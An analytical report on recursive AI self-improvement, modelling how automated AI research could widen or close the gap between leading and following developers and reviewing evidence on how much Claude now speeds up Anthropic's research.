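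Few developers are suitable for that comparison, though. Nvidia and others train on text from Qwen and DeepSeek models, so if those models learned from Claude, the defences will eventually slow these developers too. Comparing the accused developers with each other may work better. If Anthropic's counts are roughly right, Alibaba relied on Claude far more than Xiaomi did, so Alibaba's next models should lose more ground.

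## How self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one

Copied ideas, open weights and distillation have kept followers within months of the leaders. If AI takes over AI research, a lag of a few months could matter much more than it does now. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Whether he is right depends mostly on how quickly good ideas run out and how much a follower can learn from the leader.

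### From Good to Kokotajlo

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" that would work this way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a system improves its own capacity to improve, not only its performance at some task.

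Good's argument leaves open whether one group would end up far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from an unimpressive system to one far beyond human ability before anyone else could react. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements, which different groups make and then sell to one another or copy. He thought the whole economy might speed up without any one team pulling far ahead.

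In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the size of a lead with the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A project with a lead of a few weeks would finish a takeoff lasting days before its nearest rival had started, but if the takeoff lasted decades, many projects would be going through it at once. Leads in past technology races were typically between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. By this reasoning, a lead of that size would be decisive in a fast takeoff but probably not in a slow one.

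Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2019 post called *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* that even a slow takeoff could still give one developer a decisive lead. Technology would still advance much faster than it does today. If progress became ten times as fast, a developer that stayed one year ahead would be ahead by as much progress as now takes ten years.

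*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which any gap "could only grow over time" once AI does the research. RAND, an American research institute, describes a commercial version, which it calls decisive economic advantage, in which leaders reinvest their earnings from AI and followers fall further behind. A simple model shows when a gap would keep growing.

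### Two developers on the same path

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let $A$ be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a developer's methods get out of a given amount of compute. Its growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $\dot A$ is the change in $A$ per year, $R$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

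While people do the research, $R$ depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $A$. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes this substitution, and it leaves a growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth therefore speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if

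$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

This ratio, the returns to software research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the threshold with AI systems that write research papers. One system writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the second doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four systems write in four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down. If the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, the second doubling takes three papers, which two systems write in six weeks,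 and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Each doubling requires more papers than the last in both cases, but in the second case the number of systems grows faster than the number of papers needed.

Now take two developers with equal compute and no contact with each other, where the follower repeats the leader's path after a lag $L$. The ratio between them depends only on how much the leader has improved during the last $L$:

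$$\ln\frac{A(t)}{A(t-L)} = \int_{t-L}^{t} g(u)\,du,$$

where $g$ is the leader's growth rate. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows towards zero and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is steady and the ratio never changes. If $r$ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up, and in the model the ratio grows without limit.

For a numerical example, let the lag be four months and let efficiency grow at a rate of three times a year at the start, so that $g_0 = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If $A$ starts at 1, the leader's path is

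$$A(t) = \big(1-(\lambda-\beta)\,g_0\,t\big)^{-1/(\lambda-\beta)}.$$

The table gives the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's.

| Years | $\lambda-\beta=-0.2$ | $\lambda=\beta$ | $\lambda-\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.44 | 10.6 |

The follower is four months behind in every cell. Most of the growth in the last column comes in the final year, so someone who watched the ratio for only the first two years could easily conclude that the gap was stable.

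A ratio of efficiencies converts roughly into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how ECI scores rise with compute, and their estimates imply a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the gap in the last column grows from about 2 points to about 15. For comparison, the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points.

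The two developers in the table have the same compute. If the leader has more, the gap in software can grow even when $r$ is below 1, because the leader runs more AI researchers. In that case the ratio of efficiencies tends towards

$$\left(\frac{C_L}{C_F}\right)^{r/(1-r)},$$

where $C_L$ and $C_F$ are the two stocks of compute. With $r = 0.75$, a developer with twice the compute would eventually have software eight times as efficient. It would take a long time to get there. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.8$, two developers that start level would be only a factor of 2.9 apart after four years. Still, diminishing returns don't bring isolated developers together unless their compute is equal.

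### When the follower can learn from the leader

Hanson's objection was that developers aren't isolated. Suppose that ideas leak steadily, and that the leaks alone would shrink the logarithm of the ratio, $D$, at a rate of $c$ a year. For small gaps,

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx \big[(\lambda-\beta)\,g - c\big]\,D,$$

so the gap widens only while $(\lambda-\beta)g$ is larger than $c$. In the table's last column, this product starts at 0.22. If $c$ is 1, which would remove 63 percent of $D$ in a year, the ratio falls from 1.42 to about 1.05 over three and a half years.

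It starts to rise again once the leader is improving about 150-fold a year, because the leader's growth rate keeps climbing while the leaks stay the same. But the leaks might grow too. If a follower used its own AI to read papers, reproduce methods and test them, its copying would speed up along with the leader's research.

Copying could also work with a fixed delay. If the follower can reproduce each of the leader's advances two months later, its lag falls from four months to two, and the ratio after four years is 3.7 instead of 10.6. But the ratio still grows without limit if $r$ is above 1.

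Whitfill, the economist who wrote the 2025 paper with Wu, has a more serious objection. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a rival could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop any of the earlier models. In the model, both developers then have equally good AI researchers, but the follower still has easier ideas left to find. The quantity $A_L^{\beta}-A_F^{\beta}$ stays constant while both terms grow, so the follower catches up faster when the leader improves faster. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the ratio falls from 1.42 to less than 1.01 in four years.

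This requires the leader to sell its best model promptly, and to sell rivals enough access to match its own use. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for four months, a follower four months behind will have an equally good model of its own by the time it can rent the leader's, so it gains nothing by renting. Cloutier and colleagues estimated a delay of 114 days, nearly four months, for Claude Fable 5. Whitfill doubts that a leader could stop rivals from using a released model this way, and the distillation campaigns of 2026 support his view, but a leader that releases late enough doesn't have to stop them.

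### Estimates of r

Economists can estimate $r$ from history. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, then $R^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ must have grown at the same rate, and $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8–2.4) |
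| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Better methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, so Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was about 1 to 4, higher than most of these results. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer whose stock of chips has stopped growing.

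None of the estimates in the table comes from language models, and the figures for language models vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5 times a year, for pretraining small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole training process. If research effort triples each year, these rates imply an $r$ of about 0.4 and 2.1, respectively. The measure of effort is also poor, because counting the researchers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from others, and headcounts at AI companies include people who do no research.

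Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single measure of returns, $r$, combines two things that should be separated. Efficiency is how much research AI gets from a chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The standard model treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one, which implies that enough first-year students could do the work of the person who led OpenAI's first GPT models. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Efficiency and capability therefore each have their own returns, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

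He estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Progress kept speeding up in 49 percent of his simulations. The efficiency value was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and the result depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to lasting acceleration, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

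Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. To reach the threshold, they calculate, research productivity would have to rise by about 15 percent for every extra ECI point. Anthropic engineers' reports of their own speed-up, which are probably too high, imply a rise of about 9 percent per point since early 2025. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold. But this is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

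The best estimates of $r$ under full automation are close to 1, so small errors in the data can change whether the model predicts a shrinking gap or an exploding one.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would happen after a developer fully automated its research. They define this as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also assume that the developer gets no more chips and never pauses for safety or legal reasons. They ran the model many times with different values for its main inputs:

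| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

If a developer achieves full automation, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent. They define a year of AI progress as what software and compute together have recently produced in a year. They assume that software supplied half of that, so software alone would have to make six years of progress at its recent rate to produce three years of AI progress. They don't estimate how likely full automation is.

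Davidson and Houlden's results for one year depend little on self-improvement. To fit six years of software progress into one, software has to improve six times as fast as before. Even if progress got no faster after the initial speed-up, the range they chose for that speed-up would give a 60 percent chance of this. Their headline forecast therefore rests mainly on their estimate of the initial speed-up, which comes from small surveys of researchers and their own calculations.

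Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. The estimated chance of three years' progress within four months is 41 percent, about twice what it would be at a constant speed. If a leader had no contact with a follower four months behind, the leader would have a 41 percent chance of being three years ahead at some point, by today's standards, and a 12 percent chance of being ten years ahead.

Much of that gap could open up even with $r$ at 1. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how many equally useful AI researchers a developer could run on the same chips, and they assume that this number has recently doubled every three months. A developer with a four-month lead could then run about 2.5 times as many researchers as a follower with the same chips. If automation makes progress eight times as fast, the leader's software doubles almost 11 times before the follower automates, and the ratio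 rises to about 1,600. If automation only doubles the pace, the ratio rises to about 6. A single large speed-up can therefore produce the lead that Kokotajlo described, even without an intelligence explosion.

Their median $r$ of 1.2 is fragile as well, because every adjustment they make to reach it is larger than the 0.2 that separates it from 1. They start with 1.4 for image recognition, double it because better training makes each AI more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements in post-training. They then lower it to 3 because the developer will have no extra compute for experiments, and to 1.7 because its researchers will have no new, larger scale of hardware on which to look for easy ideas. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for the ideas that people will have used up by 2030.

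### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do research still have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If a developer has a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments than before, most of the researchers may have to wait for chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra compute. Whitfill and Wu worked out when an intelligence explosion is possible.

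| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\lambda > \beta$ | Better thinking can replace experiments |
| Exactly 1 | $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$ | Compute's share of research, $\gamma$, lowers the returns |
| Below 1 | $\beta < 0$ | Ideas would have to get easier to find |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, since a fixed group of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

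The elasticity estimate is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make thinking and compute good substitutes.

But realistic experiments need more compute as models get larger. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the latest model a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

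So the same data support opposite conclusions, and they include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction matters little if it stayed constant, but they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed a lot.

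A better reason to think the elasticity isn't zero is that AI could get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to catch bugs before a run starts, to stop runs as soon as the result is clear, and to test more ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of any given size. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5.

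Davidson and Houlden use the middle case, an elasticity of 1, in which thinking and compute each supply half of the research input. But they reduce $r$ by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for a fixed stock of chips. They argue that the number of experiments near the frontier hasn't grown much, because models have grown as fast as compute. If useful experiments had instead grown as fast as the number of researchers, $r$ should be halved. Their remaining steps would then give an $r$ of about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

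A strict compute bottleneck would still favour the developer with the most chips. If progress depended only on experiments, the ratio of two isolated developers' software efficiencies would eventually equal the ratio of their experimental compute raised to the power $\lambda/\beta$. With the values used above, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, twice the compute would make software 2.8 times as efficient. This advantage would come from the leader's larger data centres, and a head start with a slightly better AI researcher would matter little.

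### Training time and the limits of software

In the equation, better software speeds up research immediately, but in practice a developer has to train the next model first. Ord calls the length of one improvement cycle the generation time. He shows that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, efficiency can't become infinite in finite time, however much each generation improves.

When generations get shorter, the same lag in months puts a follower more generations behind. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency and takes six months. A follower four months behind is then less than one generation back, and the leader is about 1.6 times as efficient. If the generation time falls to one month, the same follower is four generations behind and the leader is 16 times as efficient. If generations can't get shorter than one month, the ratio stays at 16.

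A developer can use part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten its next training run. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain could cut the next run to a third of the length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. When Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in their simulations, the results hardly changed.

Acceleration could also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. If two stages of training each take half the compute and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth, the total falls by slightly less than half, and further gains in that stage barely reduce it. AI may also improve mostly at tasks that a computer can check, including the optimisation of its own training. A leader could then have far more efficient software but gain much less of an advantage in other kinds of work.

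Software must reach a limit as well, since no program could run a human-level mind on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden guess that it could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation. Part of this estimate comes from a comparison with people, who seem to learn with about a ten-thousandth of the computation that Davidson and Houlden assume for training the first such AI. The rest comes from ways AI might learn better than a brain, and they admit that much of it is guesswork. The largest historical gain they found was about a hundredfold, over three years. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement.

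The limit on software improvement determines how far apart two developers can get. In the example with a four-month lag and $\lambda-\beta = 0.2$, if software could improve only tenfold, the ratio would never exceed 1.7. If it could improve a millionfold, the ratio would reach about 47. In both cases the follower would reach the same limit four months after the leader, and the gap in software would disappear.

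## How much AI now speeds up AI research, and for whom

The gap that self-improvement can open between two developers depends on how much AI helps their research now and on whether both get that help. Published figures range from about 2 to 52 because some measure how much more code developers produce with AI, some how much faster they finish particular tasks, and some how much faster their research progresses overall. A large increase in code may speed up overall progress only slightly.

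| What increased | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it | 52 | The original program |
| Productivity, by Anthropic employees' own estimate | 12 | Working without AI |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 | 2024 |
| Efficiency with compute on eight research tasks | 2.3 | The best human experts |
| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | About 2 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

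### More code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

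Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains part of the difference. If a fraction $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

times as fast. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the engineer gets through 1.8 times as much work. Even instant coding would only double it. Anthropic has already met this limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

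Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that a similar limit applies to the amount of code. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and coding took up half of researchers' time, instant coding would only double both the research and the code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, so they must now be using more of it for each piece of research, and some of it is probably worth less. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, which nobody would have spent on them.

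Employees' own estimates have a different weakness. In March 2026 the median answer among 130 people in Anthropic's research teams was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

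People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had saved them 20 percent of their time. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' error is still a warning, because they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

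### Running experiments and choosing them

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The trend across models is more informative, and it shows that they are rapidly getting better at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

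Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestions 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

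The researchers had chosen poorly in all of these cases. In a separate set of 127 moments where they had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers choose well nine times out of ten, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion for about 24 percent of all choices.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people on eight new, longer research tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining. Each participant, whether a model or a person, had up to 40 hours on one H100. Participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Twenty-four experts took part, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

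Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the compute to reach the same score. An average run cost \$282, compared with \$9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

Recent models get to a good result much sooner than earlier ones, but improvement in the models' final scores has not clearly accelerated. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

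Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent one either, so the tasks may leave too little room for invention to show a difference between models and experts. A more serious limitation is that every task comes with a quick and reliable score. When the team hid the scoring on four tasks, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure.

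TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is hard to test because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of safety research proposals and estimated that researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Anthropic reviewed work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work from 0 to 5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement.

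According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 percent of the work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. These figures are shares of work and don't measure how much faster it gets done. If the 26 percent took no human time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's staff would get through only 1.35 times as much work.

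### Overall progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. Progress was 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

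METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). So if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20 percent without AI. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

Individual employees may become far more than twice as productive while overall progress only doubles. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, while Anthropic's own estimate implied a figure nearer 40. The employees' figure was 12, but METR considers such polls of employees very weak evidence.

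Something other than AI research assistants could have caused the acceleration. In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos's abilities. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in compute is not the explanation. New training methods are harder to rule out. The best public models began improving 90 percent faster in April 2024, a change Epoch AI links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Progress has therefore nearly doubled in speed before without AI doing much of the research.

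Anthropic's index may also exaggerate the acceleration, because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. Readers can't examine most of the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic, though. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR also judged that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

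The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the process can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to continue without ever larger inputs. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that developers already need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI too, just to maintain the current pace of progress.

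Naam estimates that the loop has 0.1 to 0.2 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, far below the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. In a simple loop that returns a fraction $x$ of each gain, an initial gain eventually grows to $1/(1-x)$ times its size, which is 2.5 times at 0.6 but only about 1.2 times at 0.15. Naam wrote that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published almost six weeks later, weakens the claim that nothing has sped up, but the single doubling it reports does not amount to runaway acceleration.

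METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. These are plans and predictions, so they can't show whether AI has sped up research at those companies as much as at Anthropic.

### If the follower gets less help

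Even without a runaway loop, a one-time doubling in pace could widen the gap between developers if only one of them had it. A follower that is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and that gets no help, stays six months behind for the next six months because it is still passing levels that the leader reached before the speed-up. After that, it needs a month to cover what the leader covered in two weeks, so the lag grows by half a month every month.

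The table shows the position one year after the leader speeds up, assuming the old pace was 14 ECI points a year. Both developers start with a lag of six months and a gap of 7 points.

| Follower's pace | Time lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 months | 21 points |
| 1.5 times as fast | 6 months | 14 points |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 7 points |

With equal help, the follower has the same distance to make up but covers it in half the time. In the middle row, the lag first falls to four months, while the follower is passing levels that the leader reached at its old pace. From the fourth month on, the lag grows at a rate of three months a year. By the end of the year it is back at six months, and the capability gap has doubled.

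In autumn 2026, followers' measured lags ranged from about two months on a general index to six or seven months in hacking. These lags fit the lower two rows better than the first, so followers have probably shared in much of the speed-up. But distillation and copied methods could also have kept the lags short, and the measurements leave out the leaders' unreleased models.

### Renting the same research assistant

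When a leading developer sells access to its best model, rivals can use that model for their own research, and some research with agents costs little. In one project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

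People chose the experiment's problem and wrote its scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Still, almost any developer could afford to run the same experiment. Anthropic says that even Alibaba got access to Claude, although Anthropic refuses to sell it in China.

AI therefore speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals' only if the leader keeps its best model to itself for a while, or if rivals can't afford to run as many copies of it.

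### Withheld models and late releases

Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. In April the company gave selected organisations access so they could find security flaws, but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. The related Claude Fable 5 went on general sale in June, so for at least two months most rivals couldn't buy access to a Claude model of that class.

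But they could soon rent something similar from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 came out in April, and UK AISI's tests suggested that it was about as good as Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Similar hacking ability doesn't mean the two models are equally good at research, but the release shows how quickly a competitor can undo a restriction. One leader's secrecy matters much less if followers can buy the best assistant on sale from another.

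By the autumn Anthropic had three newer models that it hadn't released, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively, so Model 2 had been finished for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. The unreleased models also affect the measured acceleration, which was about 1.7-fold in an earlier Anthropic estimate that didn't include the newest of them and 1.9-fold in METR's, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

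On TasteVal's recent trend, a three-month head start gives a developer a model that gets twice as much out of each hour of experiments. Final scores are improving more slowly, and on that trend the newer model does only about 15 percent better.

The employees' estimates give a figure in between. They reported about twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model as with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If Redwood's guess holds across the range, so that every fivefold gain in staff speed doubles overall progress, then a twofold gain speeds up progress by

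$$2^{\ln 2/\ln 5} \approx 1.35.$$

With Anthropic moving at twice its old pace, a similar developer that had only Mythos 5 would move at about 1.5 times the old pace. The middle row of the earlier table shows this case. After a year, the capability gap has doubled and the lag, after a dip, is back at six months and growing. This estimate is rough because it rests on informal polls and a guess.

Leading developers would gain more from a longer delay before release, and they may come to want one. The introduction to Naam's essay quotes a social media post which says that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company puts AI that can do AI research ahead of models that sell. A developer with that priority might prefer to use a model for some months before letting rivals rent it. Safety testing can cause the same delay even if the developer doesn't want one. But each month of waiting loses sales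 that would pay for compute, and the developer risks losing customers to a competitor that releases first.

Leading developers would keep some of their advantage even if they released every model immediately, because rivals would also need to know how to use the models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap". If he is right, Anthropic's methods of organising its agents give it an advantage beyond the model itself.

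### The same model with a tenth of the agents

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. The supervision project cost roughly \$22.50 for each hour an agent worked. At that price, 30,000 agents working around the clock would cost about \$5.9 billion a year, while MiniMax's research compute budget of \$141 million would pay for about 700. These dollar figures are rough because many of Anthropic's agents probably do cheaper work, but Anthropic can still pay for far more agents than MiniMax can.

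Suppose two developers use the same model, but the leader runs 1,000 agents and the follower runs 100, which is about the ratio of Anthropic's research compute to Zhipu's. If every agent worked on a different problem and every result was useful, the leader would get ten times as much research done.

Some agents repeat one another's work, so the growth model of self-improvement raises research effort to the power $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, ten times as many agents produce about four times as much research.

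The returns are lower still if all the agents work on the same problem and the developer can use only the best idea. Suppose that each agent's idea improves a model by 1 percent on average, and that large improvements are exponentially rarer than small ones. The expected gain from the best of $N$ ideas is then

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

percent. That comes to 5.2 percent for 100 agents and 7.5 percent for 1,000, so the leader gains only 1.4 times as much from each round.

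Progress also comes from sources other than agents, such as published ideas. Suppose these sources supply half of the follower's progress and both developers share them equally. If the leader's overall pace is $v$ times the follower's, the follower covers in one month what the leader covered in $1/v$ months. Once the follower has passed the level the leader had reached when this difference arose, its lag grows by $1 - 1/v$ months every month.

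| How the agents' work adds up | Leader's research output (follower = 1) | Leader's overall pace (follower = 1) | Growth in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result counts | 10 | 5.5 | 10 months a year |
| Some duplication ($\lambda = 0.6$) | 4 | 2.5 | 7 months a year |
| Heavy duplication ($\lambda = 0.3$) | 2 | 1.5 | 4 months a year |
| Only the best idea counts | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 months a year |

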